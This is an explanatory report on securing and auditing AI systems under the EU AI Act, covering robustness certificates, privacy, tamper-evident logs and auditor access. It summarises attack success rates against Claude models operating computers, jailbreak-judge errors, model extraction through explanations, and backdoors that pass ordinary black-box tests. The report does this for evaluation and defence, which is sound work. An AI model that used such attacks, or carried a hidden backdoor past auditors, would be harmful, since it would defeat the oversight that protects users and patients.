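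A low average attack success rate can mask a high rate in one scenario, as Anthropic's July 2026 tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, show. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, attackers would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. They succeeded in only one, where around 7.5% of their attempts must have worked. A customer whose work resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average, so providers should report results for each scenario as well as the overall rate.

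A defence that blocks every attack in one setting can fail in another. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The software developer Simon Willison discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attacks. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those in the test, and Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

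Scoring errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if an automated judge wrongly records a success with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. With a 1% error rate and 100 attempts, that is again 63%. A judge can also miss real successes, which is more dangerous because nobody investigates a clean result. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. The scan company should have a radiologist review every attempt scored as a success and a sample of those scored as failures.

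### When mathematics can replace testing

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer for a particular input, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get this guarantee. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The more consistently the copies produce that answer, the larger the change the guarantee covers.

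Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large. With two possible answers, the guaranteed radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

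The radius measures the total change to the image, found by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or changing 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

The proof works because a small change to the scan shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues considered all models that give the answer with probability p on the original cloud, and found the one whose probability falls most after the shift. Even for that model, the probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where d is the size of the change. The answer stays the same if this probability is above one half, which is true when d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed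 from p and σ alone.

The company can't know p exactly, so it has to estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 90 of 100 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower bound on p is about 0.84 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.49. If 1,800 of 2,000 agree, the radius is about 0.61. Smoothing therefore takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives 2,000 model runs per image as a typical number.

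One proposed check needs a single run for the certificate instead of 1,950. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits only how often the check wrongly approves an image on average, here to 5%, and doesn't cover any particular image or group. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a hospital would want to know whether the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of patient.

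Even full smoothing has a small chance of issuing a false certificate, typically below 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes it unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. That standard seems too strict, since ordinary attack tests leave far more uncertainty. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model was correct on 67% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3, they needed more noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%. Later methods do better, but the noise that hides an attacker's changes also hides details such as a small collapsed lung.

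A certificate also covers much less than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it shows the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a scan so that the software misses a collapsed lung, the software may certify the wrong answer. The usual certificates don't cover rotated or shifted images, and they don't protect against backdoors or model theft. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to find weak points, so the company should not show them to every user.

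Certificates for text are less developed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image in a prompt that combines images and text, and leaves the text for future research. For the scan company, a certificate is good evidence that small pixel changes won't alter a particular result, but the company needs other evidence for any other claim.

### Does the defence break another duty?

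A defence that changes how a model learns can also change the model's accuracy, what it reveals about people and which people it makes mistakes about. The AI Act requires accuracy and measures against bias, and the GDPR protects the people whose data is used in training. Nolte and colleagues point out that providers are expected under Article 9 to balance these requirements, and that researchers still disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy or fairness. The company therefore has to measure the effects on its own system.

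Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about individuals by adding noise during training. Its formal definition compares two sets of training data that are identical except that one contains a particular patient's record. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

P(outcome in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number δ is a small allowance, often around one in 100,000, by which the probabilities may exceed the main limit. Besides adding noise, engineers limit how much any one record can influence each step of training.

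The definition directly limits membership inference. An attacker's guess that "this patient was in the training data" is itself an outcome, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members of the training data (the false-positive rate) can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of real members (the true-positive rate). With ε = 5, the same bound is 148%, which sets no limit, so the company would have to measure the leakage by attacking the model.

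The attacks used to test a defence should also be adaptive, meaning that they take the defence into account. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examined what a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, reveals about the data behind it. Removing revealing pieces cut an ordinary attacker's score to 0.548, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attackers who adapted to the defence scored 0.694.

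Improving a model's security can also weaken privacy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to resist altered images. This training made it easier to infer whether an image was in the training data (membership inference), increasing the attack's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. This is probably because the training teaches the model to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of each training image, which gives each image more influence on the model and makes its presence in the training data easier to detect.

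Later work suggests that training a model to be adversarially robust doesn't always weaken membership privacy. In *Trade-offs between membership privacy and adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) found some settings where ordinary models overfit more than robust ones, and others where robust models overfit more. The amount of training data made a large difference, so a company with few scans of a rare disease should be more worried about losing privacy this way than one with millions of routine scans.

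Differentially private training can conflict with fairness. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that it reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training data. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender lost much more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. The method limits each record's influence, which restricts learning from unusual examples most, and adds noise, which more easily obscures patterns that only a few records share.

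Newer methods of differentially private training can also reduce the loss of accuracy and the gaps between demographic groups. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada and colleagues (2023) started from models already trained on other images and used private training only for the final adjustment. Accuracy came within a few percentage points of the best non-private results on four datasets, two of them medical. The private medical models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) found that gaps between groups mostly shrank or barely changed when developers chose a model design suited to private training.

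The early experiments are therefore a reason to test both defences rather than reject either. The scan company should run its attack, membership inference and accuracy tests on the same version of the model, and break down the accuracy results by patient group. If children account for 4% of collapsed lungs and detection among them falls from 90% to 70%, overall detection falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Small groups are also hard to measure. If the company has scans of only 50 children with collapsed lungs and the software flags all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

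### From results to a decision

Somebody has to decide whether the company's attack reports, certificates, privacy tests and accuracy figures together show that the product is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that can support this decision. Its author states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains how the evidence supports each one. Engineers have long used such arguments, often called "safety cases", for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The AI Act doesn't require one, but it would be a sensible way to organise the technical documentation.

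The scan company's main claim might be that an attacker with an ordinary hospital login will not expose patients to unacceptable risk. Part of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images rarely fool the software | Failed campaigns by testers who did break a weakened version; certificates for small pixel changes | Rotated or cropped images; a newly published attack |
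| Staff would notice a successful attack and limit the harm | An unannounced drill with planted images; the time taken to return hospitals to an earlier model | A drill only during office hours |
| The defence does not expose patients in the training data | Adaptive membership inference tests; the values of ε and δ | Tests on an earlier version |
| The defence does not disadvantage a group of patients | Missed cases by age, sex and type of scanner | Too few scans of children |

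The last column is the most useful because it makes the people writing an assurance case look for reasons they might be wrong. Without it, they may just collect favourable documents. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the people behind its safety case had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

An assurance case can also make a decision look more certain than it is. If the company is 95% confident in each of the four claims and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. If the claims share an assumption, such as that nobody can steal an administrator's account, an error in that assumption could undermine several of them. Kaur's method measures the weight of a single piece of evidence but does not specify how to combine different kinds, which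 still depends on judgement.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur compares the harm of releasing an unsafe system with the harm of delaying a safe one, a ratio that has to be judged because statistics can't supply it. Suppose a decision-maker considers the unsafe release 100 times worse and begins with even odds. To favour an attack success rate of 0.5% over one of 1% strongly enough to justify release, they would need 915 independent trials in which no attack succeeds. For rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, they would need 92,097.

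Someone at the provider has to choose that factor and accept the residual risk. This should be a senior manager who can delay the release and did not build the defence. A radiologist should advise them on what a missed case means for a patient. A notified body may judge whether the provider has met the law's requirements, but it does not take over the risk. The hospital can knowingly accept only the risks that the provider has disclosed, so the instructions for use should describe the remaining weaknesses in terms that staff can act on.

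Patients carry most of the risk but do not sign the written acceptance of it, so the acceptance should include an estimate of how many patients an attack could harm and how seriously, not just a statement that the attack success rate is below 1%. It should also list the model version it covers and the events that would reopen the decision, so that nobody can use an old signature to release a retrained model.

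## How can records made for oversight avoid becoming a security risk?

Oversight records do least harm when they contain little personal data, when the company can destroy that data without damaging the rest of the record, and when each reader sees only the detail they need. A record that lets an authority check an AI system can also expose personal data or help someone attack the system. A log of the emergency-call software could list callers' addresses and overdoses. Its technical documentation describes which attacks worked in testing. If the software explains why it gave a call priority 3, a caller can work out what to say to get priority 1.

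### What the two laws require

The AI Act sets separate retention periods for logs and documents. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer. *Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

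The ten-year retention list includes test logs, which Annex IV makes part of the technical documentation, but not operating logs. If the scan company pastes patients' images into a test report, it will have to store them for a decade. It should instead put only a digital fingerprint of the images in the report and keep the images themselves in an archive with its own deletion date. Once the images are deleted, however, nobody can repeat the test.

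The GDPR, by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation), forbids keeping people identifiable for longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation), and in many cases lets people demand erasure. According to Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, the two laws are in tension because the AI Act regulates product safety while the GDPR protects a fundamental right.

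Logs can easily become sensitive. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from the Spanish supervisor, lists confidentiality and timely deletion among its principles. But its sample log for an insulin system includes the patient's glucose levels and other medication, and its sample log for a workplace attendance system includes an image of each recognised face. Anyone who stole either log would learn a lot about the people in it, though perhaps little about the AI.

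The law settles part of the conflict. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from special rules on bias detection and regulatory test environments, so a company must comply with both. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That seems right, because the GDPR allows companies to keep data they are legally required to keep and exempts that data from the right to erasure.

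This exception covers only data that the log must contain. If someone who called an ambulance asks for erasure a month later, the dispatch company can refuse to erase that data. But Article 12 doesn't list fields for dispatch software, so the company can't justify keeping the caller's name just by citing the AI Act. It has to show that it needs each field. The designer therefore makes most of the important decisions, including which events to log, which details to attach, and how long beyond six months to keep them.

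The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Police face recognition shows why it must be possible to delete part of a log record and keep the rest. Article 12 requires remote biometric systems to record the reference database they searched and the input that led to a match. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they must have an authorisation or request one within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that search, but they must still document every use in the police file. The system therefore has to be able to delete the personal data while keeping proof that the search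 took place.

Sometimes the company must stop deleting records. Under the European Union amendments, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep all the data it considers necessary to assess compliance. A log that automatically erases records after six months therefore needs a way to exempt particular ones.

### Choosing what to record

The dispatch company should first decide which events to record. AESIA suggests going through the risk register and deciding, for each measure against a risk, whether the company needs a record to prove that something happened. For example, the company needs a record of when the fixed rule about breathing overrides the model, because it will want to know how often that happens, but it doesn't need to record every movement of a dispatcher's mouse.

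aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* links the purposes in Article 12 to ordinary engineering records. A log of the model's outputs can show when its behaviour drifts, while identifiers for each dataset and training run let engineers trace a bad ranking back to the data behind it. Those identifiers are especially good value, because they contain nothing about callers.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from the way people and systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. The dispatch log should therefore show whether the software displayed a warning and what the dispatcher did next. If the company adds an AI agent, the log also needs to link the agent's steps, because the leaks that Kaptein and colleagues warn about are visible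 only in the sequence.

One record might look like this:

```
event      dispatcher changed priority from 3 to 1
time       14 February 2028, 03:12:09
call       c81f77d0 (random reference)
step       4 of this call
model      version 4.2
warning    shown: call-taker disagreed with model
user       u3391 (random reference)
```

The record deliberately omits the transcript because the ambulance service already keeps a recording of the call, and a second copy would give a thief a second place to find what was said. The company could save an encrypted transcript for the few calls that lead to a complaint or an incident, because investigators may need to rerun the model on exactly the same words.

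### Why hashing a phone number doesn't hide it

The next step is to separate identities from events. The log uses a random reference for each call, and the ambulance service holds the only table that links references to callers. Someone who steals only the log gets times and priorities but can't look up a neighbour's calls. They may still recognise a call from a newspaper report of an accident at 3:12, so the log remains personal data.

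Many engineers would instead replace the phone number with its hash. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can calculate the data from the fingerprint. But an attacker can still find the phone number by hashing every possible number and seeing which fingerprint matches. If phone numbers in a country have nine digits, there are only a billion to try. A single high-end graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second with a common hash function, so trying them all takes a tenth of a second. A ten-digit patient number takes one second.

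Adding a different random value to each phone number before hashing, and storing that value in the record, only slows the attacker down. They have to repeat the search for each record, which takes about 28 hours for a million phone numbers.

The company can solve this problem by combining each phone number with a random 32-byte secret key, using a keyed hash such as HMAC, and storing the key elsewhere. An attacker without the key could not feasibly guess it. Anyone who has the key can still try all billion possible numbers, so it needs the same protection as the phone numbers themselves. A keyed hash also gives a repeat caller the same code every time, which helps the company find someone testing which phrases bring an ambulance faster but also reveals who calls every week. Random references are safer wherever the company doesn't need to link calls from the same caller.

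### Encryption, access and expiry

The company encrypts the sensitive fields of each logged call with a separate key and stores the keys on another system. A million keys of 32 bytes take up only 32 megabytes. Staff can't search encrypted fields, so the company leaves a few fields, such as the time and the model version, unencrypted.

Access depends on role. Engineers see error counts and model versions. The security team sees logins and query patterns but no medical details. A clinical safety officer can open a particular call after entering a reason, and the system logs that access. No one should be able to both read records and delete encryption keys, since that person could find an embarrassing call and make it unreadable.

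Data on ethnicity or health that the company uses only to look for bias should stay out of this log. Article 4a forbids passing such data to other parties and requires the company to delete it after correcting the bias, which is difficult if the data is in a log that both provider and deployer read.

When an encrypted record expires, the company deletes its key. Copies of the encrypted text may survive in backups, but nobody can read them unless the company has also kept a backup of the key. Deleting keys is much easier than finding every copy of a record. It also makes exceptions simple, because a company ordered to retain data only has to stop the deletion of certain keys. The GDPR doesn't state whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so the company should explain its reasoning in the data protection impact assessment and delete the encrypted text as well where it can.

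### Making tampering evident

An intruder, or an employee with something to hide, may want to rewrite the log. A hash chain makes this visible. The fingerprint of each record also covers the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes record 500, fingerprint 500 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The weakness is that to prove record 500 belongs to a chain of a million, the company has to hand over nearly a million later records.

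A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each record to produce a fingerprint, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one fingerprint, the root, is left. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, this takes 20 rounds.

To prove that one record is in the tree, the company provides the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each of the 20 levels. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with the first fingerprint and hashes again, repeats this for each remaining fingerprint, and compares the final result with the root. At 32 bytes each, the 20 fingerprints total 640 bytes, and doubling the number of records would add only one more. The checker learns almost nothing about other calls, so the company can prove one event to a bereaved family's lawyer without disclosing anyone else's record.

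None of this helps if the company keeps the only copy of the root, because whoever rewrites the log can also calculate a new root. The dispatch company could send the root to all twelve ambulance services every hour. Anyone who altered an old record would then also have to alter all twelve services' copies to hide the change. The public logs that let browsers detect fraudulent website certificates use Merkle trees in a similar way.

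The company should encrypt each record before hashing it. If it hashed the readable text, someone could guess the contents of a short record, such as a phone number, and check each guess against the hash. Hashing the encrypted text also means that deleting a key leaves the tree intact, so the log still proves that the record existed even though its contents can no longer be read. In the face-recognition case, this would let the police destroy the image and keep the evidence of the search.

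### What a tamper-evident log can't prove

A valid proof shows that a record hasn't changed since the company sent out the root, but not that the record was true. If three dispatchers share a login, the log can name the wrong person and the proof will still be valid. If the company sends out roots hourly, an intruder also has up to an hour to change a record before anyone outside has its fingerprint.

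Missing events are a bigger problem. If the software crashes, or someone switches logging off for ten minutes, the remaining records still form a valid tree. The only remedy is to compare the log with something outside it. If an ambulance service's telephone exchange counted 4,212 emergency calls on a Saturday and the log contains 4,197, the 15 missing calls need an explanation. The company can also place test calls at random times and check that each one appears in the log. Numbering the records also helps, but it only reveals records lost after the software has numbered them.

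A dishonest company could also show different versions of the log to different ambulance services. The services can detect this in seconds by comparing roots, but nobody will do so unless it is part of someone's job.

### What explanations give away

Explanations can leak both the model and its training data. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) studied model theft through gradient explanations, which give the rate at which the output changes with each input.

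Suppose the credit-scoring company calculated its score as a weighted sum of 30 facts about the applicant. An attacker who sees only scores needs 31 well-chosen applications to work out the 30 weights and the constant. But if the company explains each score with its gradient, the explanation is the list of weights. The attacker can then work out the entire model from one explanation and its score, so limiting queries would not help.

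Neural networks take more work. Milli and colleagues proved their result for networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

Each unit adds a fixed amount, aᵢwᵢ, to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. As the attacker moves the input along a line, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches, and the change then reveals that unit's weights. The attacker finds the switching points by repeatedly halving the interval. The number of queries grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If two models have the same number of hidden units, copying one that takes a million pixels as input requires about as many queries as copying one that takes 30 facts. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, but in experiments on two standard image collections, practical versions of the attack needed orders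 of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used only predictions.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested whether explanations of a model's outputs reveal which examples were in its training data, an attack called membership inference. Their simplest attack measured how much the numbers in an explanation varied and labelled the example as training data when the variation was low. This can work because training tends to make a model confident about the examples it has seen, so small changes to those examples affect its output less. Gradient explanations leaked significant information on some datasets, but the risk differed a lot between datasets. Explanations made by altering the input and observing the output appeared to leak less.

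Later attacks make that last result less reassuring. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the features that an explanation marked as important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. It generally fell further for training examples. They found leakage across seven explanation methods, even when the attacker did not know the training data or the model's design, and the existing defences they tried were ineffective. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) studied advice such as "you would have got the loan if you earned €3,000 more" and used the size of the suggested change to infer whether a person's record was in the training data.

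The law doesn't require the explanations that leak the most information. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

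A rejected applicant needs to understand the decision, challenge mistakes and perhaps do better next time. Every way of reducing leakage affects at least one of these needs.

| Mitigation | What it does to an attacker | What it costs the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Give the main reasons in words, without numbers | Removes the exact weights | Can't tell how close the decision was or how much would have to change |
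| Explain only real decisions, not invented applications | Stops the attacker choosing inputs freely | Can't try out options before applying |
| Limit explanations per account | Slows copying of complex models | Almost nothing for one person, but a consumer group can't compare many cases |
| Add random noise | Blurs weights and signs of membership | Two identical applicants may get different reasons |
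| Explain a simpler substitute model | Hides some details of the real one | May give reasons that played no part in the decision |

The credit-scoring company should probably combine the first three. It could give each real applicant the main reasons and the data behind them, so that someone whose income the bank recorded wrongly can spot the error. Staff who investigate complaints could see the full numerical explanation on a system that logs each use. The substitute model is the worst choice because it doesn't help the applicant and may breach the court's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied.

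### Different documents for different readers

The same principle applies to documentation. The company writes one full technical file and derives shorter versions from it for people who need less.

| Reader | What they need | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, provider, general logic, main limits | Detection thresholds, attack examples, supplier details |
| Customers | Tested level of security, safe settings, warning signs, remaining weaknesses that staff can act on | Instructions for repeating an attack |
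| Authorities and notified bodies | The full file, including failed tests and accepted risks | Passwords, keys and personal data they don't need |

The first two rows are less separate than they look, because providers of most systems in the AI Act's listed areas must register them in a public EU database and include the electronic instructions for use, with exceptions notably for law enforcement and migration. The dispatch company's instructions will therefore be public, even though Article 13 requires them to describe the level of cybersecurity the company has tested. The company can use them to warn that some callers may exaggerate and to tell dispatchers to check any call with a warning. It should put the phrases that fooled the model in a confidential notice to the ambulance services. The scan software is a medical device outside the listed areas, so its instructions don't go into the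 database.

When a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the European Union amendments require the original provider to give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, along with the system's known limitations and failure modes. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a use. Attackers could exploit the failure modes, so the provider should share them under a confidentiality agreement and record who received them.

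Authorities must protect business secrets and other confidential information, but the full file will exist for ten years in several organisations, so the company should assume that it may leak while the product is still in use. Withholding thresholds and attack examples only delays attackers, so the company should record a residual risk for any defence that depends on keeping them secret.

A company that keeps separate versions may also be tempted to tell the public one thing and the authority another. It can make this harder by hashing the full file on the day of release and printing the 32-byte hash in the public summary. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document. If the authority asks for the file three years later, it can use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten the file.

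## How can an auditor examine a system without exposing its secrets?

An auditor can examine a system without taking away a copy. The auditor can work on the provider's premises, or the two sides can use special hardware or cryptography that releases only the results of agreed tests. Every arrangement still depends on trusting somebody, and none lets an auditor answer every question they might have.

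### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. An auditor of the scan software would upload scans and see which ones it flags.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind an answer or the signals passing between some of the model's layers.
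- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and lets the auditor train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers how the provider built the system and uses it. It can include training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds, so an auditor might read a model's whole development history and still only be able to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model's internals but can't copy the parameters.

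### Is querying enough?

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that this is insufficient because a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none. For example, scan software with a backdoor could pass a million ordinary test scans.

An auditor who has the parameters can calculate which changes to an image would most affect the model's answer, instead of finding them by trial and error. Many black-box attacks began as white-box attacks on an openly available model and were then tried on a closed one. The auditor can also alter the model's internal signals directly, which can expose a hidden trigger more easily than searching through possible inputs. Briefly training the model further on a few examples can show whether it still has abilities that the developer tried to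 remove.

Access to a model's internals can sometimes also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the credit-scoring model treats applicants differently by religion. Black-box tests on matched applications may find no difference, but they can't rule one out. The evidence is stronger if the auditor also finds that no classifier can work out an applicant's religion from the model's internal signals, because the model then seems to lack the information it would need to discriminate. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about chatbots that flatter a user's political views.

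The case for deeper access is convincing in principle, but it rests on a survey of research techniques. Casper and colleagues did not give two teams different levels of access to the same system and count the faults each found, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Several of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would do more thorough work with more access.

Developers' most serious objection to giving auditors access is leakage, since each auditor becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues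 reply that a model's parameters need not leave the developer's servers, and that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because developers regularly recruit from their competitors.

Another objection is cost, since few people can analyse a model's internals, and Casper and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest starting with high-stakes uses and the most advanced models. That seems sensible, because a small provider that expects attacks only from people with a hospital login may learn more from a month of good black-box attacks than from a month studying neurons.

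Trade secrets are harder to handle, because a developer can claim that protection for an embarrassing test result as well as for a valuable training method. Casper and colleagues expect developers to resist giving auditors deeper access unless the law requires it.

Some developers have nevertheless given auditors more access since 2024. METR worked from an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR (2026) did the same for its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to backlist's repost of *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. Auditors in these cases mostly gained outside-the-box access,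 so the argument for giving them access to the parameters has had less effect.

A developer can also withdraw voluntary access at any time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### What the AI Act lets authorities see

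The AI Act requires providers to grant access when a notified body assesses their system. Annex VII, which describes this assessment, starts with outside-the-box access. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its task, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. The provider must also let it into the premises where staff design, develop and test the system.

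The notified body can access the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request. The Act as adopted in 2024 also applies these rules to assessments under product laws, so they matter for the scan software.

Market surveillance authorities have similar powers under Article 74. They get full access to documentation and data where they need it. They can also demand source code if they need it to assess conformity and tests and checks based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Unlike Annex VII, which mentions parameters but not source code, Article 74 doesn't mention parameters. An authority that wants them can probably rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which lets authorities require technical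 data and access to embedded software.

The better reading of "insufficient" is that a test is insufficient if it can't settle the question. If ordinary tests first had to reveal a problem, nobody could use these powers to look for a well-hidden backdoor, because such a backdoor leaves ordinary results looking normal. A notified body that wants the scan company's parameters should therefore explain which attack it is looking for and why queries could not rule it out.

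Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. For certain systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities develop themselves, the technical documentation stays on those authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

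These rules don't guarantee that anyone outside the company will examine the system. Providers in most of the Act's listed sensitive areas assess themselves, so an authority might not ask the dispatch and credit-scoring companies for the file until something has gone wrong.

### Five ways to grant access

**On-site review** is the simplest arrangement. The auditor works at the provider's office, on its equipment, and leaves with notes that the provider may have checked. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site review the preferred format for AI but not yet feasible. By October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access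 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

**A restricted research interface** lets the auditor work remotely. In one version, the provider supplies a mock model and mock data. The auditor writes a test using these, sends it in, and the provider runs it on the real model and returns the result. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. Part of a neural network multiplies a list of n input signals x by a table of weights W to produce

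y = Wx

If the interface shows both x and y, an auditor who can obtain n suitably different pairs can calculate every weight in W without seeing W. So the provider has to restrict what the interface returns and how often. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

**Trusted hardware** runs the test inside a protected area of a chip. The chip encrypts the memory it uses, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed on, a step called attestation. The provider then loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted tests, and only the results come out.

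In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases including the keys for attestation. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. That's a serious weakness in an audit, because the provider may own the machine and have the strongest motive to cheat. The two sides should use a machine in a data centre that neither of them controls.

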